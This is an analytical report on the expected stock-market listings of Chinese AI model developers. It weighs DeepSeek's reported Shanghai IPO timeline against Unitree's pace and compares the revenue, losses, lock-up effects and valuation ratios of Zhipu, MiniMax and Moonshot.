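On 15 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek planned to hire Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer. Yan was a partner at GL Ventures, the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, which has no stake in DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026) reports that a Chinese trade publication lists MiniMax among Yan's main investments. Despite its headline, the article described only a plan to hire Yan. 刘 wrote in November that Yan took up the post in late September.

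Appointing a finance chief fits the reported plan, since a finance chief oversees the accounts and disclosures that a listing requires. But it is weaker evidence than the choice of a bank, because DeepSeek was also negotiating a very large private funding round and building data centres, and would have needed someone to manage its money even if it never listed.

### Reports from October to December

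According to TechNode, the Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that DeepSeek was speeding up preparations for a possible Shanghai listing in early 2027. This was the earliest listing date in the main reports.

The November reports mostly repeated older claims. On 19 November 杨 wrote that preparations were continuing and that DeepSeek reportedly planned to start the listing process before the end of the year. 刘 cited market talk that DeepSeek would apply by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. Neither mentioned that tutoring had begun.

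MiniMax's tutoring record became public one day after the company signed its tutoring agreement, and the press quickly reported it. DeepSeek attracts at least as much attention, so the lack of any such report by 6 December suggests that its tutoring had not started. The disclosures of the CSRC's Zhejiang office, which covers Hangzhou, would show whether it had. Any record there would be under the company's registered name, 杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司, rather than the brand name "DeepSeek".

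That name ends in 有限公司, which marks a limited company, whereas a joint-stock company's name ends in 股份有限公司. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) still used the limited-company name on 26 November, after the latest change in the register. DeepSeek therefore does not seem to have converted to a joint-stock company, as every STAR Market applicant must. Unitree converted about two months before it began tutoring.

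### Whether the reported dates are feasible

The table shows when DeepSeek would finish each remaining step if it began tutoring on 15 December 2026 and converted to a joint-stock company during tutoring. In the fastest case, tutoring takes three months, the exchange accepts the application the day tutoring ends, official reviews are as quick as Unitree's, and the share sale starts as soon as the CSRC registers it.

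| Step | Time Unitree took | DeepSeek, fastest case | DeepSeek, at Unitree's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | About 4 months | Mid-March 2027 | Mid-April 2027 |
| Preparing the application, with any confidential pre-review | About 4 months | Mid-March 2027 | Mid-August 2027 |
| Exchange review | 73 days | Late May 2027 | Late October 2027 |
| CSRC registration | 31 days | Late June 2027 | Late November 2027 |
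| Share sale and start of trading | 48 days | Mid-July 2027 | Mid-January 2028 |

Even in the fastest case, DeepSeek would narrowly miss the second quarter of 2027. Gordon's date was reasonable in July, because a company that started tutoring by the end of October could have listed by 30 June if its reviews and share sale took as long as Unitree's. By December, DeepSeek would have had to get through the process faster than Unitree, whose review was already unusually quick.

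The Wall Street Journal's date of "early next year" is harder to defend, because three months of tutoring from mid-December would use up almost the whole first quarter before the exchange had accepted an application. DeepSeek could reasonably apply early next year, but it is implausible that its shares would start trading then. Applying by the end of 2026, which 刘 was still citing as market talk in November, would also require DeepSeek to skip most of the normal tutoring period.

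The timeline Reuters reported is the easiest to meet, because DeepSeek could begin the listing process by registering for tutoring by 31 December 2026. The 2027 listing target that Bloomberg reported is also still possible, but only if DeepSeek prepares its application faster than Unitree did.

Other model developers have moved more slowly. MiniMax was still in tutoring four and a half months after starting, and Zhipu had not listed in Shanghai more than five months after reaching its final tutoring inspection. Both already trade in Hong Kong, which may complicate their applications. Regulators could also speed up DeepSeek's listing, because they want strategic technology companies to list on the mainland.

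### Why Shanghai rather than Hong Kong

钛媒体 connected DeepSeek's plan to the Shanghai exchange's June guideline for AI developers with little revenue, and described the rules as a perfect fit for DeepSeek. The guideline appeared four weeks before Bloomberg's report, which is consistent with a connection, but whether DeepSeek needs it depends on when the company applies to list.

*冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026) reports, citing figures from The Information, that DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That implies 2025 revenue of about 48 million yuan, far below the 300 million that Shanghai's fourth listing standard requires. An application that used 2025 as its latest full year would have to rely on the fifth standard and the new guideline. If DeepSeek waited until spring, it could apply with audited 2026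 accounts and should qualify under the fourth standard, which would make the application simpler.

The nearly $500 million in annualized revenue in The Information's July headline is a rate of about 280 million yuan a month, not a year's actual sales. Two months at that rate would exceed the total reported for January to July, so the figure may reflect only a short period of very high sales.

DeepSeek's ownership also makes Shanghai the easier choice. In November its direct shareholders were Liang (25.6%), three mainland partnerships (74% combined) and the state AI fund (0.39%), according to a filing reported in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (2026). Unlike Moonshot or StepFun, DeepSeek has no offshore parent to dismantle, and most of its known investors are Chinese companies and funds that can hold mainland shares. The filing also shows that the state fund bought the roughly 1 billion yuan of the second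 round that did not go through the new partnership.

DeepSeek would also not need the CSRC's clearance for overseas listings, which includes a national security test, if it listed on the mainland. In November DeepSeek expanded its registered business to include value-added telecoms services, according to 东方财富网. Chinese law limits foreign ownership in that industry, which could complicate a sale of shares to foreign investors in Hong Kong.

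One advantage of Hong Kong is that DeepSeek could keep its application private for longer and publish its results less often than in Shanghai.

### What DeepSeek would gain from a listing

Liang wants to use the IPO proceeds to offer core researchers better share incentives, according to Reuters' sources cited in 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026). 投资界 reported that DeepSeek set up an employee share plan after its first funding round and allots shares at that round's valuation. A listing would let employees sell those shares once their lock-ups ended.

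Reuters' sources also expected DeepSeek to spend the proceeds on computing and research. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2025, according to The Information's figures in 黄. Its net loss over that period was only about 715 million yuan, presumably because much of the spending went on equipment whose cost the accounts spread over several years.

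At that rate of spending, the 156 billion yuan from the two private rounds would last about eight years, or less than three if spending tripled. 钛媒体 reported that ByteDance plans capital spending of 200 billion yuan in 2026 alone. Whether DeepSeek has enough money therefore depends on how closely it intends to match its largest rivals' spending.

黄 argued that DeepSeek's main problem was its complicated ownership, not a shortage of cash. Some investors with allocations in its funding rounds had set up further investment vehicles to bring in other people's money. One Hong Kong family office told the Financial Times that it had received offers of DeepSeek shares through eight channels. Liang had begun checking the final investors himself. A listing would replace this informal trade with trading under public rules, but DeepSeek would have to sort out much of its ownership before the exchange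 approved the listing.

DeepSeek may already have changed its funding terms to suit a listing. In September 腾讯科技 expected new investors in the second round to accept a lock-up of about three years instead of five, to match the listing requirements. If so, that is better evidence of DeepSeek's intentions than another forecast of the listing date, because the company would have set its contract terms to allow for a listing.

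### Reasons to doubt the plan

刘 recalled that Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list and that listing was not his goal. According to 投资界, Liang turned investors away for years because he feared they would push DeepSeek to release commercial products early and to list.

He has since accepted outside money, so his earlier refusals are weak evidence of what he will do next. But that money makes an IPO less necessary. DeepSeek's latest valuation is about 615.5 billion yuan according to press reports, or about 605 billion according to the share figures in the company register. If it sold 10% of its enlarged share capital at either valuation, it would raise 67 billion to 68 billion yuan. That would roughly equal CXMT's record but be much less than DeepSeek raised in its second private round. It would raise more at a higher valuation. An unnamed market insider told 腾讯科技 that DeepSeek could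 be worth 1.5 trillion to 2.5 trillion yuan once listed, but the article gave no calculation to support that range.

Disclosure is probably the greater obstacle. Liang has given even his investors little information, and the leak of his remarks to them helped halt the second funding round in July. A listed DeepSeek would have to disclose its earnings, its spending on chips and the risks it faces. It would also have to explain in its prospectus who is behind the partnerships. 钛媒体 questioned how the interests of investors such as Tencent and CATL would be converted into shares they could sell.

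钛媒体 also expected Liang to give up some control, but this objection is weaker. Apart from the state fund's 0.39%, he appears to control all the votes, so he would still have about 90% after selling a tenth of the company to the public. Shanghai also allows founders to hold shares with extra votes, as Unitree's founder does. Liang would keep control but lose some freedom, because public shareholders have legal protections that his current investors gave up.

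The exchange may also have doubts, because its guideline says AI developers should have a clear plan to make money and, according to Fan and Li, DeepSeek's managers have told investors that research comes before short-term commercial products. DeepSeek's rapid revenue growth should help ease that concern. The investigation by China's internet regulator into data that DeepSeek allegedly sent to Claude could be harder to deal with, because the exchange and the CSRC may want to wait for the result.

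No outside shareholder appears able to force Liang to list or to stop him, so the decision is largely his, and he can change his mind quickly. Days before some investors expected to sign, DeepSeek told them by word of mouth that it was suspending the second funding round, according to Fan and Li. It reopened the talks less than two weeks later.

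## Judging whether an expected listing will happen, and at what price

A company that the press expects to list may never do so, or may sell its shares for much less than predicted. Outsiders can't examine Moonshot's accounts until it publishes a listing document. But Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax do similar work and have reported results since they listed, so they are the best guide to what investors may pay for the next model developer to list.

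### Checks a reader can make

| Check | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Audited revenue and losses | Prospectus or annual report | Research spending rises by more than gross profit |
| Cash left | Cash and debts in the accounts | Less than a year's spending, or large debts due soon |
| Dependence on a few customers | The prospectus's figures for the five largest customers | One customer or partner supplies much of the revenue |
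| Price relative to revenue | Valuation divided by revenue from the same period | A much higher ratio than listed rivals have |
| Demand in recent offerings | Final prices, later trading, and discounts on new shares | Smaller offerings or steep discounts |
| Lock-ups about to end | Prospectus and exchange filings | Far more shares become free to trade than trade already |
| Government restrictions | Regulators' notices and foreign sanctions lists | An open investigation, or reliance on restricted chips |

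Government restrictions can stop a listing. Most other problems lower the price, and a company with plenty of cash may then decide to wait, so large private funding rounds make a listing less certain.

It is hard to judge how much a company depends on a few customers before it publishes a prospectus, though there are some clues. Zhipu's biggest customers increased their daily use of its models 98-fold, while total use grew about 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, according to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). If both figures cover the same period, Zhipu was becoming more dependent on its biggest customers. Moonshot may come to rely on a few partners. It is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for 30% of what they earn from hosting Kimi K3, according to 杨's *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026).

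### Zhipu's and MiniMax's results

In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's revenue was five times that of a year earlier, and MiniMax's was nearly four times. Each company had more revenue in those six months than in all of 2025. The table uses figures from 虎嗅网 for Zhipu and from 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源* for MiniMax, converted at 6.73 yuan to the dollar. Brackets show comparisons with the first half of 2025.

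| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million (up 400%) | $117 million (up 283%) |
| Gross margin | 26.4% (was 50%) | 17.9% (was 12.1%) |
| Research spending | $317 million (up 34%) | $297 million (up 139%) |
| Net loss | $308 million (down 12%) | $358 million (down 11%) |
| Adjusted net loss | $291 million (up 12%) | $293 million (up 111%) |

Hong Kong doesn't require an audit of half-year results, so they are less reliable than annual accounts. But they still follow accounting standards, unlike annual recurring revenue.

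Headlines about the results mostly used the net loss, which made both companies seem to be getting closer to a profit. But the adjusted loss grew at both. It leaves out items such as staff share awards and changes in the value of financial instruments. Those changes can be very large before an IPO because investors in start-ups often hold preferred shares that the accounts treat as debt. When the company's valuation rises, this debt grows and the company records a loss without paying out any cash. MiniMax's net loss for 2025 was $1.87 billion, but its adjusted loss was $250 million, according to 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元*.

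Moonshot's prospectus could show a similarly large net loss, because its valuation rose about eightfold between the end of 2025 and July 2026. The adjusted loss will be a better guide to the company's spending, but it won't show the full cost of buying chips and servers, because the accounts spread that cost over several years.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for a model developer are mainly computing. MiniMax's margin was higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But its margin for all of 2025 was 25.4%, according to 虎嗅网's *解禁日一涨一跌，智谱和MiniMax的分化之路* (2026), which implies a margin of about 34% in the second half of 2025 and a fall of nearly half over the next six months.

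Zhipu's margin also fell, from 41% in 2025, because its business changed. It used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers. In the first half of 2026 it earned 86.5% of its revenue from its online platform, mainly by charging software developers for each use of its models through an application programming interface (API). The API business is less profitable than the installation business was, but the API margin rose from −0.4% to 24.6% in a year.

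Neither company looks short of cash. MiniMax raised about $2 billion in July, enough to cover more than three years of adjusted losses at the first-half rate. However, HK$6.5 billion of that came from bonds that mature in July 2027, according to 金融界's *1个智谱≈8个Minimax，港股“AI大模型双雄”面临解禁大考* (2026). Bondholders can convert them into shares at HK$335 each, but would have no reason to at the late August price of HK$314. If the price stays below HK$335, MiniMax will have to repay about $830 million. Zhipu is under far less pressure to raise money, having raised about HK$71 billion between July and September.

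### Share prices since January

| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, January | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Highest price | HK$2,980 (22 June) | HK$1,330 (March) |
| 2 July | HK$1,754 | HK$356.80 |
| 10 July | HK$1,640 | About HK$269 |
| Late August | HK$1,195 (31 August) | HK$314 (midday, 27 August) |

At the end of August, Zhipu's shares traded at ten times their offer price but 60% below their June peak. The company was worth HK$556.4 billion, or about $71 billion. MiniMax was worth about $14 billion, counting the shares it sold in July. Its shares were 90% above their offer price but 9% below their first-day close of HK$345.

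Zhipu's shares then fell sharply in September. They traded at HK$1,230 at midday on 1 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). About two weeks later, the company sold new shares at HK$714, 42% lower. New shares usually sell at a discount, but MiniMax's discount in July was only about 10%, so most of the difference probably came from a fall in the market price.

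### What happened when the lock-ups ended

In Zhipu and MiniMax's first six months on the market, less than 3% of each company's shares were free to trade, according to 虎嗅网, though 第一财经's *千亿解禁压顶* (2026) put MiniMax's figure at less than 6%. With so few shares available, a little buying or selling could move the price a long way. The first lock-ups ended on 8 July for Zhipu and 9 July for MiniMax, freeing shares worth $11.5 billion, according to Zoe SL Chan's *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (2026).

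Investors had begun selling well before then. Both companies' shares nearly halved in two weeks, according to 财新网's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026), published on 12 June. Ten days later, Zhipu's price had more than doubled to its record high. It fell nearly 17% on 2 July.

When the lock-ups ended, Zhipu's shares rose 13% on 8 July, while MiniMax's fell 18% on 9 July and another 9.7% the next day.

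The number of shares released explains part of the difference. Zhipu released 5.76% of its shares. MiniMax released about 153 million, or 48.9%, according to 金融界, though other counts are as low as 107 million. The type of investor also mattered. State-backed industrial investors held many of the Zhipu shares, and 虎嗅网 thought they were unlikely to sell soon. MiniMax's holders included venture capital funds that had paid very little for their shares and have to return money to their own investors.

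MiniMax's share price fell even though investors holding more than 80% of its pre-IPO and cornerstone shares had said they would keep them. Such promises are therefore weak protection for other shareholders. The fall doesn't prove that the early investors broke their word, because other shareholders may have sold for fear that the early investors would sell.

The end of the lock-ups can't fully explain either company's fall. Developers had mixed reactions to MiniMax's new model, M3, and the company halved the price of its flagship model a week after raising it. Stricter rules on AI companions, one of its main consumer products, were due to take effect on 15 July. On 10 July MiniMax announced the sale of 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each, which gave investors another reason to sell. Zhipu's shares fell 19% the same day, two days after it had agreed to sell new shares at HK$1,588 each.

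虎嗅网 reported that Hong Kong technology shares whose lock-ups ended between 2022 and 2025 fell by an average of about 4% in the following three months and by 7% in six months. MiniMax's two-day drop was much larger, but by 27 August its shares were 6% above their close on the day the lock-up ended.

In January 2027, staff and other holders of about 40% of Zhipu's shares can begin selling in stages, according to 第一财经. That is about seven times the portion released in July. MiniMax's founders can also sell from January. Moonshot hopes to list in the same quarter, so its IPO may have to compete with large sales of its closest rivals' shares. Moonshot's own lock-ups will matter later in 2027. Its investors look more like MiniMax's than Zhipu's, and those who bought at the late-2025 valuation of $4.3 billion will have a large profit to take.

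### Moonshot's price relative to its revenue

Dividing a company's valuation by its revenue gives a rough measure of how expensive it is. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June, and in July it was raising money at a valuation of more than $30 billion, which is more than 100 times that revenue. The later valuation of $50 billion is about 167 times the June figure.

The ratio of 167 is misleading because it combines an autumn valuation with revenue from June. 杨 cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August, after the launch of Kimi K3. At a $50 billion valuation, the ratio is about 50. *中国AI双雄冲刺港股*, an October article from 华尔街见闻, reports that Moonshot expected $2 billion for December, which would lower the ratio to 25.

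The next table compares the four developers. The last two columns use actual revenue, scaled up to a full year. Moonshot's figure is an upper limit that assumes its monthly income never fell in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek's figure is based on reported revenue for January to July.

| Company | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue | Ratio | Actual revenue at an annual rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
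| MiniMax | $14 billion (August) | $0.8 billion (August) | 17 | $233 million | 60 |
| Zhipu | $71 billion (August) | $1.6 billion (August) | 44 | $284 million | 250 |
| Moonshot | $50 billion (October) | $1 billion (August) | 50 | At most $184 million | At least 270 |
| DeepSeek | $90 billion (October) | $0.5 billion (July) | 180 | $121 million | 740 |

Moonshot's private investors valued it slightly more highly, relative to revenue, than public investors valued Zhipu at the end of August. The comparison was similar on 10 July, when Zhipu was worth about 93 times its recurring revenue of $1 billion, close to Moonshot's ratio of 100.

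The gap widened in September. At the HK$714 price of its new shares, Zhipu was worth about $44 billion, or 28 times its August recurring revenue. Moonshot would be worth $28 billion at that ratio and $17 billion at MiniMax's. To be worth $50 billion at Zhipu's ratio, Moonshot would need about $1.8 billion in recurring revenue, which is close to its December target. Listing at $50 billion or more therefore depends heavily on meeting that target, unless its rivals' shares recover.

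### Why recurring and audited revenue are not comparable

Audited revenue covers a full past year, while annual recurring revenue is one recent month multiplied by twelve, so recurring revenue is much higher at a fast-growing company. Zhipu's August income was about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as in the entire first half. Its valuation at the end of August was 44 times its annual recurring revenue, but about 660 times its audited 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan.

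晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* also explained that "ARR" can stand for either annual recurring revenue or annual run rate. Annual recurring revenue traditionally covers software subscriptions, which bring in fairly steady monthly income. An annual run rate is based on all recent income, which can include one-off projects. LatePost found that Zhipu and MiniMax had not clearly explained which they meant, although Zhipu disclosed that it had multiplied August platform revenue by twelve.

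Much of this income is less dependable than the word "recurring" suggests. Moonshot gets more than 70% of its revenue from API use, according to *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026). API customers generally pay for what they use, so their spending can drop as soon as a rival releases a better or cheaper model. Moonshot's August figure may also be unusually high because it came a month after the popular launch of K3.

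Moonshot gave its June and August figures to investors while it was raising money, so it had a reason to present them favourably. Its prospectus should make it possible to check them. Hong Kong requires accounts no more than six months old, so a prospectus published in March 2027 would have to cover the period to at least September 2026. If annualised recurring revenue was $300 million in June and $1 billion in August and did not fall afterwards, Moonshot should report at least $190 million for the third quarter. A much lower figure would mean that August was exceptional or that the company defined recurring revenue loosely.

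### Money for computing, or too high a price for losses

Supporters of the listings argue that these companies have strong products and need money for computing power to sell more of them. Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions after K3's launch fits this argument. Zhipu also cut the computing cost of each token, the small unit of text that models process, by 80% from the start of the year, according to 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). MiniMax's founder told investors that the company wants its next model, M3.1, to cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch, 刘 (2026) reported in *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*.

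Sceptics think investors are paying for technological hopes that may never be realised. 凤凰网's *Kimi启动IPO，赶在市场不再按梦想定价之前* (2026) argued that 2026 was probably the last year in which independent model developers could list at prices based on such hopes. It said that a leading model now keeps its advantage for only a few months and that ordinary users notice less and less difference between the best model and the third best, so a strong model is no longer enough to justify a high valuation.

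The same article gives a counterexample. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter, and use of the API still grew by 400%. Many customers should have left if its model were easy to replace, but demand for AI coding tools was growing everywhere, so Zhipu may have gained customers despite its prices. MiniMax's quick price cut suggests that not every developer can charge more.

The most useful test is whether a company's gross profit, the money left after computing costs, can pay for its research. In the first half of 2026, gross profit covered 12% of research spending at Zhipu and 7% at MiniMax. At the same margins, gross profit on August's much higher revenue would cover about 62% of Zhipu's average monthly research spending and 24% of MiniMax's. Both companies will probably spend more on research, and their August margins are unknown. Even so, the calculation helps explain why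 investors valued Zhipu five times as highly as MiniMax although their adjusted losses were almost the same.

Zhipu's rapid growth supports the case for its business but does not justify every price investors have paid for its shares. From early July to the end of August, its recurring revenue grew by 60%, while its share price fell by about a third. The sceptics are right that the June price was too high for the revenue investors could reasonably expect. Their claim that investors will stop paying for future growth altogether is less convincing, because Zhipu was still worth 28 times its recurring revenue after the September fall.

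Brokers were less pessimistic than the sceptics. After the lock-ups expired in July, Haitong International said that short-term pressures were unlikely to end the rise in AI shares, according to 财联社's *智谱与MiniMax筹码风暴落地* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected MiniMax to benefit as Chinese developers stopped undercutting one another, 刘 reported. Brokers earn fees from trading and share sales, so their forecast cuts usually deserve more attention than their optimistic forecasts. Citi lowered its target price for MiniMax to HK$533 in early July, but that was still about 70% above the late August share price.

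### The October pullback

Investors became more cautious about AI hardware in October, when the valuations of data centre companies fell. Suppliers of data centre equipment had raised much of the money in Hong Kong's AI listings, so the fall affected the strongest part of the market. Citi's Simon Yuan expected investors to turn to model developers next.

Yuan's condition is that developers show a proven business model, strong growth and profitability. This is more informative than the forecast, because bankers have little reason to make listings sound difficult. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax is profitable. Zhipu comes closer to meeting the condition, since its API business covers its direct costs and has grown quickly.

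A fall in hardware valuations could also signal weaker demand for AI in general. Data centre suppliers depend on spending by AI companies, and investors who expect less of that spending may also expect model developers to grow more slowly. But the suppliers' shares may just have become too expensive, in which case developers could benefit as investors look for something else to buy.

Private investors were still interested in Moonshot. It first sought $1 billion to $2 billion in its July round but raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Moonshot had completed the round at a valuation of about $50 billion by early October, and 华尔街见闻 reported that it planned to start meeting potential IPO investors that month. Those investors'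 response will be better evidence of the IPO price than the private valuation, because they can buy Zhipu or MiniMax shares instead.

Kling AI, a video generation business owned by the short-video company Kuaishou, is preparing a Hong Kong IPO of at least $1 billion. It was valued in July at about $15 billion, excluding new investment. Kuaishou's shares have lost more than half their value in 2026, which could lower what investors will pay for Kling.

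### Listings that took longer than expected

Moonshot's planned date appears to have slipped. Reports based on Bloomberg's sources in late July and mid-September said it could list as early as 2026, but by October the earliest date was the first quarter of 2027. This change is better evidence of a delay than the unclear "six months" wording in July, but the reports gave no cause. The regulators' review, the final funding round and the investigation into data sent to Claude could each have contributed.

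Kunlunxin's wait of almost six months for regulatory approval shows that a confirmed filing and a large, well-known parent don't guarantee a quick listing.

A foreign government can interrupt an offering at the last moment. In December 2021 SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, was taking orders for its Hong Kong IPO when the US Treasury put it on a list that barred Americans from investing. SenseTime postponed the offering and refunded applicants. It relaunched about a week later without American investors and started trading before the end of the month.

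Moonshot faces a comparable risk because, ChinaTechNews reported, a White House official has accused it of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. If Washington only barred Americans from buying Moonshot's shares, SenseTime's experience suggests the company could still list. Restrictions on doing business with Moonshot could do more damage, since they might end its talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and remove revenue investors were counting on.
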